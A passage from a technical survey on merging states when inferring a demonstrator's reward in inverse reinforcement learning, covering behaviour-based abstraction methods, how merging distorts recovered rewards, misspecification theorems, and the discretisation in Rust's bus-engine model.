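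*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar failure in a simple video game. The agent had to jump over red obstacles and strike green ones. Training on randomly altered images taught it to ignore colour. This had helped in an earlier version of the game, where colour did not matter, but here it made the agent confuse the two kinds of obstacle and perform worse on new red ones.

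### Merging states in which the demonstrator acts alike

Without knowing the reward, a learner can use demonstrations to identify states in which the demonstrator acts the same way, and merge them. In *Automatic State Abstraction from Demonstration*, Cobo, Zang and colleagues (2011) do this by looking for a small set of state variables that predicts the demonstrator's actions. They call the method Abstraction from Demonstration. One variant starts with all the variables and repeatedly removes the one whose removal reduces prediction accuracy least. It stops when the next removal would lower accuracy by more than 2 per cent of its current value, or bring the total loss above 10 per cent.

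Cobo and colleagues tested the method on Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. Each state had 306 variables describing the grid around the frog. The method used demonstrations from 14 non-expert players to select 9 to 12 of these variables. An agent trained on the selected variables won about 97 per cent of its games, compared with 44 per cent for direct imitation and 31 to 55 per cent for the human players. However, the agent learned from the game's own rewards, so the experiment shows that the selected variables were enough for playing well, but not whether the rewards could be recovered from them.

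There is reason to doubt it, because merging states by best action can hide differences in their values, as it did with the fruit stalls. Q-learning can then fail to find the better action. Cobo and colleagues avoid this problem by using total rewards from complete episodes. Maximum-entropy inference on cells can't use that solution because, like Q-learning, it computes each cell's value from the values of the next cells.

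In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) add a safeguard when they transfer an abstraction from one problem to another. They package the policy that uses the merged states as an option, a routine that the agent can choose whether to run. An agent that receives rewards can learn to avoid the option when it performs badly, but a learner with only demonstrations doesn't get this feedback.

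Policy-based similarity metrics look further ahead than the current action. Agarwal and colleagues define the policy similarity metric by replacing the reward difference in on-policy bisimulation with a difference between policies:

d(x,y) = D(π(x), π(y)) + γK(x,y).

Here π is the optimal policy, D measures how much its action probabilities differ between the two states, and K is the Kantorovich distance between the distributions of next states under π. Two states are close if the policy acts similarly in them and in the states that follow. If every state in a new environment has a match at distance zero in an old one, copying the actions from the matching states is optimal.

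In the original jumping game, Agarwal and colleagues trained agents on 18 combinations of obstacle position and floor height and tested them on the other 268. When the training tasks were widely spread and the training images were randomly altered, agents that also used the policy similarity metric solved 87 per cent of the new tasks, compared with 51 per cent for agents that used neither metric and 41 per cent for agents that used an on-policy bisimulation metric. The bisimulation metric, which is based on rewards, did worse because the expected return from a jump depends on the obstacle's position, even though the correct behaviour at a given distance from the obstacle is the same.

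Ignoring reward differences helps with copying behaviour but can mislead someone who wants to recover the reward. Agarwal and colleagues describe two short routes with the same optimal actions but different rewards. Suppose each route has two steps, and each step earns 1 on the first route and 10 on the second. The policy similarity distance between the starting points is zero, but their bisimulation distance is 17.1 with γ = 0.9. An optimal demonstrator takes the same actions on both routes, so her behaviour does not reveal the difference in reward.

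Action frequencies from a soft-optimal demonstrator contain more information, but different rewards can still produce identical frequencies. Suppose a walker passes two gates, and each walk ends after a left or right turn. At the first gate, the left path is shaded and worth 2, and the right path is worth 0. At the second, the left path is worth 0, and the right path leads past a dog and is worth −2. She turns left 88 per cent of the time at both gates. If the learner merges the gates with equal weights, the average rewards are 1 for left and −1 for right. These averages predict her turns correctly but don't match the actual rewards at either gate. If the dog moves away, she will turn left half the time at the second gate, but the merged reward will still predict 88 per cent.

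Merging states by behaviour is safe when the demonstrator's action probabilities are the same throughout each cell and the transitions are lumpable. For any V that is constant on cells, every term in the reward identity is then constant on cells too. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, the demonstrator's behaviour on fine states is soft-optimal under the resulting reward. A learner can therefore group states by action frequency and split the groups until the transitions are lumpable. The resulting cells always allow a coarse reward that reproduces the fine behaviour exactly, and lifting that reward to the fine states loses nothing as long as the dynamics stay the same.

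The demonstrator's true reward can still vary within a cell by a potential-shaping term, as it does at the two gates. Changing the dynamics can reveal that difference.

A policy similarity distance of zero does not guarantee lumpable transitions, because the metric compares only the next states that the policy reaches on average. Two states can match on average even though individual actions lead to different cells. *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022) makes distances between policies easier to estimate from samples, but it does not add a comparison of transitions under each action.

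### Trading compression against fidelity to the demonstrator

Requiring identical action frequencies can leave almost every state in its own cell. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, instead trade the number of cells against how well a policy on the cells matches the demonstrator. They start from the objective

number of cells + β × (demonstrator's value − coarse policy's value),

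where the values are averages over the demonstrator's visits. A larger β gives more weight to performance. This objective needs the reward to calculate the values, and Abel and colleagues know of no efficient way to minimise it. They replace it with

H(C) + β × Σ ρ(s) D(π(·|s) ‖ π̄(·|φ(s))), summed over the fine states s.

In this version, ρ(s) is the share of the demonstrator's visits to state s, and H(C) is the entropy of the cells, which is low when a few cells receive most visits. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the demonstrator's action probabilities π to the cell's, π̄. The new objective depends only on visits and action probabilities, so the learner can calculate it from demonstrations.

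This is a form of rate-distortion problem, which asks how many bits someone needs to describe a signal with a given amount of error. Here the signal is the current state, and the error is the mismatch between the two policies. The algorithm, called DIBS, works as follows:

1. Assign each fine state to a random cell and give every cell equal action probabilities.
2. For each fine state s, calculate log ρ(c) − βD(π(·|s) ‖ π̄(·|c)) for every cell c and move s to the cell with the highest score. Here ρ(c) is the cell's share of visits.
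3. Recalculate each cell's share of visits, then set its action probabilities to the visit-weighted average over its fine states.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the changes are negligible.

The term log ρ(c) favours assigning states to frequently visited cells, while the divergence favours separating states where the demonstrator acts differently. The algorithm converges to a local minimum, so different random starts can produce different cells.

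In their main experiment, Abel and colleagues used an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms. The agent started in the bottom left corner and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. The demonstrator followed the optimal policy but took a random action 5 per cent of the time. With β = 0, the algorithm grouped all the states into one cell on average, and the coarse policy's value was about 0.45 below the demonstrator's. From about β = 1, the two values were almost equal. The paper shows partitions with 4, 5 and 9 cells, which correspond to β = 1, 2 and 20 according to the text but 2, 20 and 200 according to a caption.

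The four-cell partition roughly groups squares by the direction the demonstrator moves. This grouping is enough to reach the goal but is a poor basis for inferring why she goes there. Squares next to the goal share a cell with distant squares where she moves in the same direction, so a reward defined on these cells cannot single out the corner.

A modest β can discard much of the information about preferences. Suppose the demonstrator chooses left over right with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.6 in another, and visits both equally. The log odds, which equal the gaps between the Q-values, are 2.20 and 0.41. Merging the states replaces these with a single probability of 0.75 and a gap of 1.10. Merging improves the objective for any β below about 11, which is far above the value at which the coarse policy matched the demonstrator in the four rooms. Someone who wants to recover the reward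 should therefore choose a larger β than good performance requires.

The main theorem in the paper says that the objective without rewards limits the original one. With N the entropy of the cells in bits and k the average divergence, the bound is

N/(δ log₂(1/δ)) + β√(2k) V_max,

where V_max is the highest possible value and the theorem counts only cells with more than a share δ of the visits. The first term fails when there is only one cell, because it then equals 0.

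The second term also appears to be too small. In states where the two policies agree at the current step, the proof in the supplement by Abel and colleagues leaves out the value that the coarse policy loses at later steps. Suppose a walker earns 1 for each step along a path, with γ = 0.99, and never leaves it. An imitator leaves with probability 0.01 at each step and earns nothing afterwards. The divergence is about 0.01, so √(2k) V_max allows a loss of 14 out of a possible 100, but the imitator loses 50. Multiplying the term by 1/(1 − γ) repairs the argument if the visit shares stay the same from step to step, but it raises the bound in this example to about 1,400.

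Even when corrected, the theorem limits only how much the coarse policy loses. The argument works for any bounded reward, so it can't help the learner identify the demonstrator's reward.

Rosas extends the rate-distortion approach by letting an abstraction assign a state to several cells with different probabilities, and by compressing actions as well as states. He also proposes planning with a coarse abstraction and switching to a finer one once the remaining planning error is about as small as the error caused by the abstraction. In the four-room, taxi and key problems, the resulting policies matched optimal performance while keeping about 32, 16 and 13 per cent of the information in the state-action pairs.

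However, the rule measures the abstraction's error with a bisimulation distance that includes the difference between rewards. A learner that does not yet know the reward therefore cannot use the rule to choose cells, unless it substitutes candidate features for the reward. Once the learner has a provisional reward, it could use the rule to refine the cells, but any errors in that reward would affect the cells.

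### Alternating between the reward and the partition

Another approach is to start with a few cells, infer a reward, use it to improve the cells, and repeat. This can confirm the initial partition even when it is wrong. A lifted reward is constant on every cell by construction, so a bisimulation test that uses it finds no reward differences within a cell, and the partition passes if the transitions are lumpable. For example, a learner that starts with the two gates in one cell infers a single reward for both and finds no reason to separate them. To find a mistake, the learner needs information from the fine states, such as different action frequencies within a cell, but the two gates have the same action frequencies.

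Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2010) developed a method that builds reward features from simpler component features. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the method starts with no features, then alternates between updating its estimate of the reward and fitting a small regression tree, which divides the states by a series of yes-or-no questions. One branch might correspond to "wet and less than a metre from the kerb". The new features make the reward consistent with the demonstrations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) reports that the method works well with discrete states but is unsuitable for continuous ones. It also needs hand-designed component features, and the reward must be expressible as logical combinations of them.

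Without further assumptions, no alternating method can guarantee recovery of the true reward from one soft-optimal demonstrator in one environment, because potential shaping leaves the reward ambiguous even when every fine state has its own cell. A method that only splits cells stops after at most n − 1 splits in a problem with n states. This bound gives little information about the quality of the cells, and it does not hold when the state space is continuous.

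### Which method to use

The best abstraction depends on what the learner knows besides the demonstrations. If it knows the dynamics and has a credible list of features that the reward might depend on, it should start with cells on which those features are constant and split them until the transitions are lumpable. In a continuous space, it can group states that are within a tolerance of each other under the feature-based distance. It should then compare the demonstrator's action frequencies across the states in each cell. If they differ by more than chance and the tolerance can explain, either the list lacks a feature she cares about or she is not soft-optimal.

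A learner that knows the dynamics but not the reward can group states by how often the demonstrator takes each action in them. It can then split the groups until the transitions are lumpable, meaning that for each action, all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each group. The reward recovered from these groups can predict behaviour under the same dynamics. Before using it under different dynamics, the learner needs evidence about why the demonstrator acts alike in the merged states. That evidence might come from a second environment or from encoders trained on several tasks.

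Features are still useful when the dynamics are unknown, because they prevent the learner from merging states that differ in something the reward might depend on. The learner then has to estimate the transitions from the recorded moves and, wherever it has enough data, test whether they are lumpable.

A learner that has only demonstrations can use Abstraction from Demonstration or DIBS, or cluster states by Q-values estimated from behaviour. It should keep more cells than good imitation requires and check whether the inferred reward changes as it adds more. If the coarse policy agrees with the demonstrator, the learner is justified in using the cells for imitation, but it should not treat the reward inferred on them as an account of what she wants.

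## What reward comes back when states are merged

Once the learner has chosen its cells, it looks for a reward that explains the demonstrator's actions in each cell. If the reward can depend on both the cell and the action, the learner will find a reward that fits perfectly for almost any choice of cells.

### Why some coarse reward always fits

The reward identity applies to cells just as it does to fine states. Let π̄(a|c) be the share of visits to cell c in which the demonstrator took action a. The learner picks any function V on the cells and sets

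r̂(c,a) = log π̄(a|c) + V(c) − γ Σ T̄(c′|c,a) V(c′), summed over the cells c′.

If every frequency is positive, the observed frequencies are exactly soft-optimal for r̂ in the coarse model, even if T̄ is inaccurate.

With the simplest choice, V = 0, the inferred reward is log π̄(a|c), so a cell where the walker turns left 69 per cent of the time gives −0.37 for left and −1.17 for right. This reward does not depend on the transitions, so the fit would still be perfect if the learner scrambled its transition table. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods in effect treat the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator ignores the future.

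Requiring positive frequencies offers little protection, because merging states can turn zero frequencies into positive ones. If a walker always turns left in one fine state and always turns right in another, no finite reward makes her behaviour soft-optimal on the fine states, which is why *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes greedy demonstrators from its results. But if the two states are merged into one cell and the first gets three quarters of the visits, 75 per cent of the recorded turns are to the left. The learner then infers a preference for left of log 3, or 1.10, which reflects only how the walker divided her visits between the two states.

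### One cell, two preferences

The same problem arises with a soft-optimal demonstrator. In an invented example, one cell covers both sides of a fountain. The left path is shaded on the north side, and the right path is shaded on the south side. The walker values shade at 2, so she prefers left by 2 on the north side and right by 2 on the south side. The walk ends after one turn, so the Q-values equal the rewards.

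She turns left 88 per cent of the time on the north side and 12 per cent on the south side. If three quarters of her visits fall on the north side, the cell's record shows

0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.69.

The learner infers a preference for left of log(0.69/0.31) = 0.80, while the visit-weighted average of her true preferences is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. In general, if Δ(s) is her preference for left in fine state s, measured as a difference between Q-values, the learner recovers

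log(p/(1 − p)), where p = Σ w(s|c) / (1 + exp(−Δ(s))), summed over the fine states s in c.

The learner averages probabilities and then converts that average to a preference. To recover the average reward, it would have to average the preferences instead. The table shows the result for several cells, where a minus sign means a preference for right.

| True preferences in the two states | Visit weights | Left turns | Inferred preference | Average preference |
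|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 69% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 31% | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 74% | 1.05 | 2.00 |
| 6 and −1 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 45% | −0.20 | 0.75 |

The preferences in the top three rows are identical, but the sign of the inferred reward depends on how often the walker visits each state. An observer will conclude that she likes turning left if the recordings come from mornings when she arrives from the north, and the opposite if she arrives from the south. A learner can choose other weights for its transitions, but the merged action frequencies already reflect how often the demonstrator visited each state. To change that weighting, the learner must return to the record of the unmerged states and reweight each state's frequencies separately.

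When both sides of the fountain are visited equally often, the walker seems indifferent between left and right, although she has a clear preference on each side. The result is worse in the bottom row, where the inferred reward favours right even though her average preference is for left. A preference of six units for left on one side can raise the frequency of left turns there only to nearly 100 per cent, so the many visits with a mild preference for right determine which direction the inferred reward favours.

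The same arithmetic applies when researchers fit one set of utilities to comparisons made by people with different tastes. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), single comparisons from many contexts show whether the average choice probability exceeds one half, but this can disagree with the sign of the average utility difference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a utility fitted without regard to hidden context ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that an option is preferred to the others. When states are merged, the hidden context is the position within the cell.

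Comparisons can sometimes show that a group is a mixture, however. The usual model, Bradley–Terry, assumes that the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their utilities. Suppose half of a group prefers A to B by 4 and B to C by 4, and the other half is indifferent among all three. The group chooses A over B 74 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often. A single Bradley–Terry model that matches these rates must predict that the group chooses A over C 89 per cent of the time, but the group does so only 75 per cent of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states more generally that one such model cannot represent every mixture. Action frequencies in a cell cannot reveal a mixture in this way, because any positive frequencies can be reproduced by some set of Q-values.

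### Why varied preferences look weak

If the walker prefers left in every fine state of a cell, the inferred preference is never stronger than the average one. The curve that turns preferences into probabilities flattens as preferences grow, so a strong preference adds less to the average frequency than a weak one takes away. When the preferences vary only slightly around a mean m, with variance v, the inferred preference is approximately

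m − ½ v tanh(m/2).

For preferences of 0.5 and 1.5 with equal visits, the formula gives 0.942 and the exact answer is 0.945. The formula is unreliable for preferences as far apart as 4 and 0. Preferences with opposite signs do not always shrink towards zero, as in the cell with preferences of 6 and −1.

Statisticians know this as the effect of omitting a variable from a logistic regression. Suppose the walker divides her visits equally between the two sides of the fountain, and on some days a fruit stall beside the left path adds 2 to that path's value. The learner records whether the stall is there but not which side she is on. Without the stall, her preferences for the left path are 2 on one side and −2 on the other, and the learner infers 0. With the stall, they are 4 and 0, and the learner infers 1.05. It therefore estimates the stall's value as 1.05, about half the true value, even though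 the stall's presence is independent of which side she is on.

Leaving an unrelated variable out of a linear regression would not bias the estimate, but a logistic regression that omits one converges to what statisticians call "least false values". *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) shows that these generally differ from the true coefficients, however large the sample. The frequencies are still correct. The stall raises left turns by 10 percentage points on the north side and 38 on the south, an average of 24, and the cell's record shows the same rise, from 50 to 74 per cent. The error arises when the learner converts that rise into a reward. In models with many alternatives, the estimated effects on probabilities can shrink as well, as *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) found by dropping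 an uncorrelated covariate from simulated network data.

If the stall's presence is related to her position, the error can go either way:

| Visits on the north side with the stall | Visits on the north side without it | Inferred value of the stall (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.05 |
| 55% | 45% | 1.33 |
| 75% | 25% | 2.63 |
| 25% | 75% | −0.31 |

In the bottom row, the recovered reward implies that she dislikes the stall. The row with 55 and 45 per cent matches a warning in *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) that the estimate can fall below the true value even when an omitted influence is positively correlated with a recorded one, because shrinkage offsets the correlation's effect.

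A learner that knows which features matter on fine states can average them over each cell, but the reward parameters it recovers may still be wrong. Economists do something similar in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people choosing repeatedly among a few options. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that these models and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning lead to the same formula for the policy. In *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Geng, Nassif and Manzanares (2023) keep the reward's parameters on fine states, average rewards and transitions over the data within each cell, and fit the parameters in the resulting coarse model. They note that merging leaves an error in the parameters even with infinite data, and they bound this error by how much Q-values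 vary within cells.

The fountain example shows how that error arises. Let the reward for turning left be θx, where x is 1 on the north side and −1 on the south side, and let turning right earn nothing. Three quarters of the visits are on the north side, so x averages 0.5 and the coarse model predicts a preference of 0.5θ. Matching the inferred preference of 0.80 requires a θ of 1.60, while the true θ is 2.

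The estimate also depends on how the averaging is done. Geng and colleagues' sample-based version of the method averages separately for each cell and action, so its reward for left comes only from visits in which the walker turned left. Most of those visits were on the north side, which raises the average of x to 0.91 and lowers the estimate of θ to 0.88. If the learner instead writes the same preference as θx/2 for left and −θx/2 for right, the estimate becomes 3.27, even though the two ways of writing the reward are equivalent on fine states. All three estimates reproduce the 69 per cent exactly. Averaging both actions with the same visit weights at least removes the dependence on how the reward is written.

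### When the reward is constant but the transitions are not

The walker's preferences can also vary within a cell because the same action leads to different places. Suppose she values a bench at 4 after discounting and cares about nothing else. A left turn from the north side of the cell leads to the bench. A left turn from the south side, or a right turn from either side, leads to an empty corner. Her reward is now constant within every cell, as long as the bench has its own cell.

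With equal visits to the two sides, the coarse model gives a left turn a ½ chance of reaching the bench, and therefore an advantage of 2. But the walker's preference for left is 4 on one side and 0 on the other, so 74 per cent of the recorded turns are again to the left, which implies a preference of 1.05. If the bench's reward is fixed at 4, the learner has to give left turns a reward 0.95 lower than right turns to match the record, even though the walker doesn't dislike turning left. If the reward can depend only on the cell, the learner gives the bench a reward of 2.10 instead of 4.

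Estimating the coarse model's transitions from counts in the log makes the spurious dislike larger. She turns left more often on the north side, so two thirds of the recorded left turns reach the bench. The coarse model gives a left turn an advantage of 2.65, and the learner infers a dislike of 1.60. Lumpable transitions would prevent the spurious dislike, because she would then have the same preference in every fine state in the cell.

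### Planning on fine states: the puddle

A learner that plans on fine states avoids errors in the transitions. But if it holds the reward constant on each cell, the fit matches only the discounted visits to each cell. The demonstrator's route through a cell affects the fit only if it changes how long she spends there or which cells she enters next. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves a related result for rewards that depend only on the state. In that case, an equivalent form of the likelihood problem needs only the states that the demonstrator visited, not her actions.

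Suppose two courtyard cells each have four squares. The walker picks one cell, enters at one corner and leaves at the opposite corner by either of two three-square routes. In one cell, a puddle covers a square on one of the routes, and stepping in it gives a reward of −3. All other rewards are zero, and there is no discounting because every walk ends.

A soft-optimal walker chooses among four routes, three worth 0 and one worth −3. She enters the cell with the puddle 34 per cent of the time, and once there she takes the dry route 95 per cent of the time. If the learner gives each square in that cell the same reward r and keeps the other cell at zero, both routes through the cell are worth 3r. The model then predicts that she takes them equally often, whatever the value of r. It can match only the 34 per cent, which requires 3r = −0.64, or r = −0.21.

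This value measures the loss of choice. A cell with one good route is slightly less attractive to a soft-optimal walker than a cell with two, and the loss is limited because the puddle can remove at most one of the two routes. The value is not an average of the true rewards, which average −0.75 per square over the cell's area and −0.05 over the squares the walker steps on.

| Cost of stepping in the puddle | Crossings on the dry route | Predicted crossings on the dry route | Inferred reward for crossing the cell |
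|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | −0.38 |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | −0.64 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50% | −0.69 |

Once the puddle's penalty is moderately large, increasing it further barely changes the inferred reward. If the walker can go round the hazard without leaving the cell, a pit of acid would produce the same cell visits as a deep puddle.

The inferred reward can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the walker must cross the cell from its left edge to its right edge by one of two routes. The straight route covers two squares, one of them the puddle, and the detour covers three dry squares. She takes the detour 95 per cent of the time and so spends longer in the cell. The learner gives every square the same reward r, which makes the detour worth r more than the straight route, so it matches her visits by setting r to +3. This reward predicts her route correctly but implies that she enjoys the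 squares around the puddle. If she could choose between this cell and a dry one with the same layout and a reward of zero, the learner would predict that she picks the cell with the puddle more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but she would actually pick it 34 per cent of the time.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* recommends rewards that depend only on the state because they are less sensitive to the dynamics of the demonstrations. That advantage disappears in the courtyard because the inferred reward depends on the layout of the routes inside the cell.

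### How merging makes the record depend on history

Soft-optimal behaviour in the coarse model depends only on the current cell. The demonstrator responds to her fine state, and earlier events in the record often indicate which fine state that is. Let h be the record of cells and actions so far, and let P(s|h) be the probability that she is in fine state s given that record. The chance that she now takes action a is

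Σ P(s|h) π(a|s), summed over the fine states s in the cell.

The coarse model replaces the probabilities P(s|h) with the visit weights, which are their averages over all histories. Suppose the walker at the fountain makes two choices before changing sides, again with three quarters of her visits on the north side. If she first turns left, she is probably on the north side, and she turns left again 85 per cent of the time. If she first turns right, her second turn is to the left only 34 per cent of the time. The coarse model predicts a left turn 69 per cent of the time in both cases. An observer who sees only cells might attribute the difference between the two cases to habit, although each choice depends only on where she stands.

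The next cell can depend on history in the same way, as it did when the walker crossed gravel and then mud. If the transitions are lumpable, history adds no information about the next cell once the current cell and action are known. Her actions can still depend on the past if her preferences vary within the cell, but not if she has the same action probabilities in every fine state of the cell.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies demonstrators who respond to information missing from the record. They may act differently in states that look the same in the record because the missing information differs. Merging states creates the same situation even when the original record was complete, because the learner discards the demonstrator's position within each merged cell.

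Because of this history dependence, collecting data in the real environment and then merging it can give different results from collecting data in the coarse model. Abel proves this for learning algorithms that update their policy as they go. In his example, the R-Max algorithm learns on a merged chain of three states. It estimates each action's effects from a fixed number of tries, all made in the part of the cell where it starts, so it treats the goal as unreachable. It then makes an unlimited number of mistakes, even though a planner who knows the coarse model is guaranteed a small loss under the same merge. A learner can make the same kind of error if a demonstrator's record covers only part of a cell.

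### What theorems on misspecified models cover

An inference method assumes a behavioural model, a rule that turns a reward into a policy. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far the demonstrator's actual rule g can differ from the assumed rule f before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. The learner observes the policy g(R), where R is the true reward, and picks a reward R̂ such that f(R̂) = g(R). They call f robust to g if every such R̂ is equivalent to R, for example in the sense that both rank all policies in the same order. They also require that f can produce every policy that g produces, that the learner recovers a reward equivalent to R when the demonstrator does follow f, and that f and g differ.

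Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong weight on the entropy bonus is the only departure from the soft-optimal model that always preserves the ranking of policies. This error only rescales the reward, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the factor as the ratio of the demonstrator's inverse temperature to the assumed one. Merging states lacks this guarantee because it does not shrink every preference by the same factor. When the states in a cell are visited equally often, preferences of 2 and 2 stay at 2, preferences of 4 and 0 become 1.05, and preferences of 2 and −2 become 0.

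The theorem compares rules that take the same rewards and produce policies on the same states, so it applies to merging only if the true reward is constant on cells. In that case, f solves the coarse model, while g solves the original problem with the lifted reward and averages the resulting actions over visits to each cell. If the transitions are lumpable, f and g are identical. Otherwise, robustness requires a single entropy weight that fits the frequencies in every cell. In the bench example, a weight of 1.90 would turn the predicted advantage of 2 into the observed 1.05. But if the walker also passes through a cell where a left turn reaches the bench from every position, that cell requires a weight of 1. No weight fits both cells, so the theorem rules out robustness.

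If the true reward varies within cells, as it does at the fountain, no coarse reward is equivalent to it in the theorem's sense. Skalse and Abate assume the learner knows the demonstrator's states and actions, and they leave partial observability and non-Markov dynamics to future work. Their theorems therefore don't cover how wrong the recovered reward becomes when merging hides the demonstrator's motives or makes the process depend on history.

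They do cover a learner that has sound cells but the wrong transitions between them. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank policies identically, to 1. They prove that if the assumed transitions are wrong at all, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 is possible. The proof uses rewards that can depend on the next state, and Skalse and colleagues note that the ambiguity behind it disappears for simpler rewards. For rewards on cells and actions, the identity leads to a similar warning. If the learner keeps the same frequencies and the same V but uses transitions T̂ in place of the correct T, the inferred reward changes by

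γ Σ (T(c′|c,a) − T̂(c′|c,a)) V(c′), summed over the cells c′.

Suppose that, for one action, the transition model T̂ wrongly shifts 0.05 of probability between two cells whose values differ by 10. With γ = 0.9, the recovered reward for that action is off by 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. The demonstrations do not determine the value function V, so they put no limit on this error.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any continuous behavioural model, including the soft-optimal one, some arbitrarily small change to the observed policy can produce nearly the largest possible error in the reward. The theorem does not show that merging states in which the demonstrator acts almost alike causes such a change. The proof also relies on rewards very close to zero, where a tiny change can reverse the demonstrator's preferences, and Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such rewards.

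They have a more encouraging result for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, whose action probabilities depend on ordinary optimal Q-values, with no entropy bonus for future steps. A learner that assumes this model and needs only the optimal policy can still find it if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. In a one-step choice, merging preserves this property when all fine states in the cell share a best action. With preferences of 4 and 1, for example, the learner underestimates how much the walker prefers left but still correctly predicts that left is best.

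## How many cells to use, and how large the error is

Smaller cells contain fine states that are more alike, so merging them distorts the reward less. They also contain fewer recorded choices, which makes the estimates noisier. Economists face the same trade-off when they infer rewards from the choices of people and firms, because they often first divide continuous variables such as mileage into intervals.

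### Dynamic discrete choice and Rust's bus engines

In the dynamic discrete choice models that economists fit, the decision-maker picks the option with the highest sum of expected discounted utility and a random shock, which she sees and the researcher does not. She doesn't randomise, but if the shocks are independent and follow the type-I extreme value distribution, she appears to the researcher to follow a soft-optimal policy, as Rawat shows in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

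The standard example is *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987). Harold Zurcher supervised maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he either kept a bus's engine or paid to replace it, which reset the mileage to zero. Shocks such as a failed component or a full service bay could also affect his choice. Rust used ten years of records on 104 buses to estimate the replacement cost and how fast monthly running costs rose with mileage.

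Rust's method, nested fixed-point maximum likelihood, uses an inner loop to compute the value function for a trial set of reward parameters and an outer loop to adjust those parameters to make the recorded choices more probable. The inner loop needs a finite number of states, so he divided mileage into 90 cells of 5,000 miles. He then repeated the estimation with 175 cells. The table gives his estimates for the newer buses. Its last row converts the cost increase to dollars using the actual replacement cost of $9,499.

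| | 90 cells | 175 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | 11.727 | 11.726 |
| Rise in monthly cost per cell, in thousandths | 4.826 | 2.457 |
| Rise in monthly cost per 5,000 miles | $3.91 | $3.87 |

(Rust's text gives $3.75 for the first dollar figure.) The cost increase per cell halves because the cells are about half as wide, but the increase per mile barely changes. With 45 cells, the increase per cell nearly doubles. Rust concluded that the choice of grid did not affect his inferences.

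However, the grid hid a flaw in the model. Rust assumed that a bus's mileage in one month does not help predict its mileage in the next. The effect was strong in the raw data, but it was no longer significant at the 1 per cent level after he discretised the mileages. He attributed the difference to information lost in discretising and used the cells anyway.

Small differences in how readings are assigned to cells can also change a borderline test result. Rust tested whether Zurcher looked ahead or considered only the current month's costs, and for the older buses the test gave a p-value of 0.053. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, rebuilt the cells from the raw records and found that about 10 of the 4,292 monthly moves fell into a different category. His estimates of the two cost parameters matched Rust's, but the p-value rose to 0.078.

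### Clustering states by their Q-values

Mileage is a single variable, and costs change smoothly along it. With many variables, a regular grid needs far too many cells. *Machine Learning for Dynamic Discrete Choice* (2018) notes that economists usually have little intuition about how to discretise a continuous variable, even though the predictions of dynamic models are sensitive to such choices. Geng and colleagues let the demonstrator's behaviour determine the cells:

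1. Estimate the Q-value of each action in the fine states.
2. Define the distance between two states as the largest difference in Q-value over the actions, max |Q(s,a) − Q(t,a)|, and sort the states into a chosen number of clusters with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Treat the clusters as cells and fit the reward's parameters by nested fixed-point maximum likelihood.

The first step requires more than the recorded choices. Action frequencies reveal the differences between Q-values within a state, but potential shaping leaves their overall level undetermined. Geng and colleagues use an earlier method of theirs, deep PQR, which relies on an anchor action whose reward is already known. If a₀ is the anchor action, the reward identity can be rearranged as

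V(s) = r(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)],

where the expectation is over the next state after a₀. Only one V satisfies this equation, and the Q-values follow from Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s). A wrong assumption about the anchor's reward therefore produces wrong clusters.

In Rust's model, replacing the engine has the same Q-value at every mileage, because the mileage returns to zero. So the distance between two mileages is the difference in the value of keeping the engine. Cells can be wide where extra miles hardly change that value, but must be narrow where it changes quickly.

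### The bound on the parameter error

Let θ* be the true reward parameters and θ̃ the parameters that the coarse model would yield with unlimited data. The Q-error ε is the largest difference in Q-value, over all states and actions, between a fine state and the centre of its cluster. Geng and colleagues prove that

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ 4ε/(C_H(1 − γ)).

The proof starts at the true parameters, where the coarse model's Q-values differ from the fine ones by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The average log-likelihood of the recorded choices therefore drops by at most twice that amount, 4ε/(1 − γ). If the likelihood curves sharply around its peak, parameters whose likelihood is this close to the maximum must lie near the peak.

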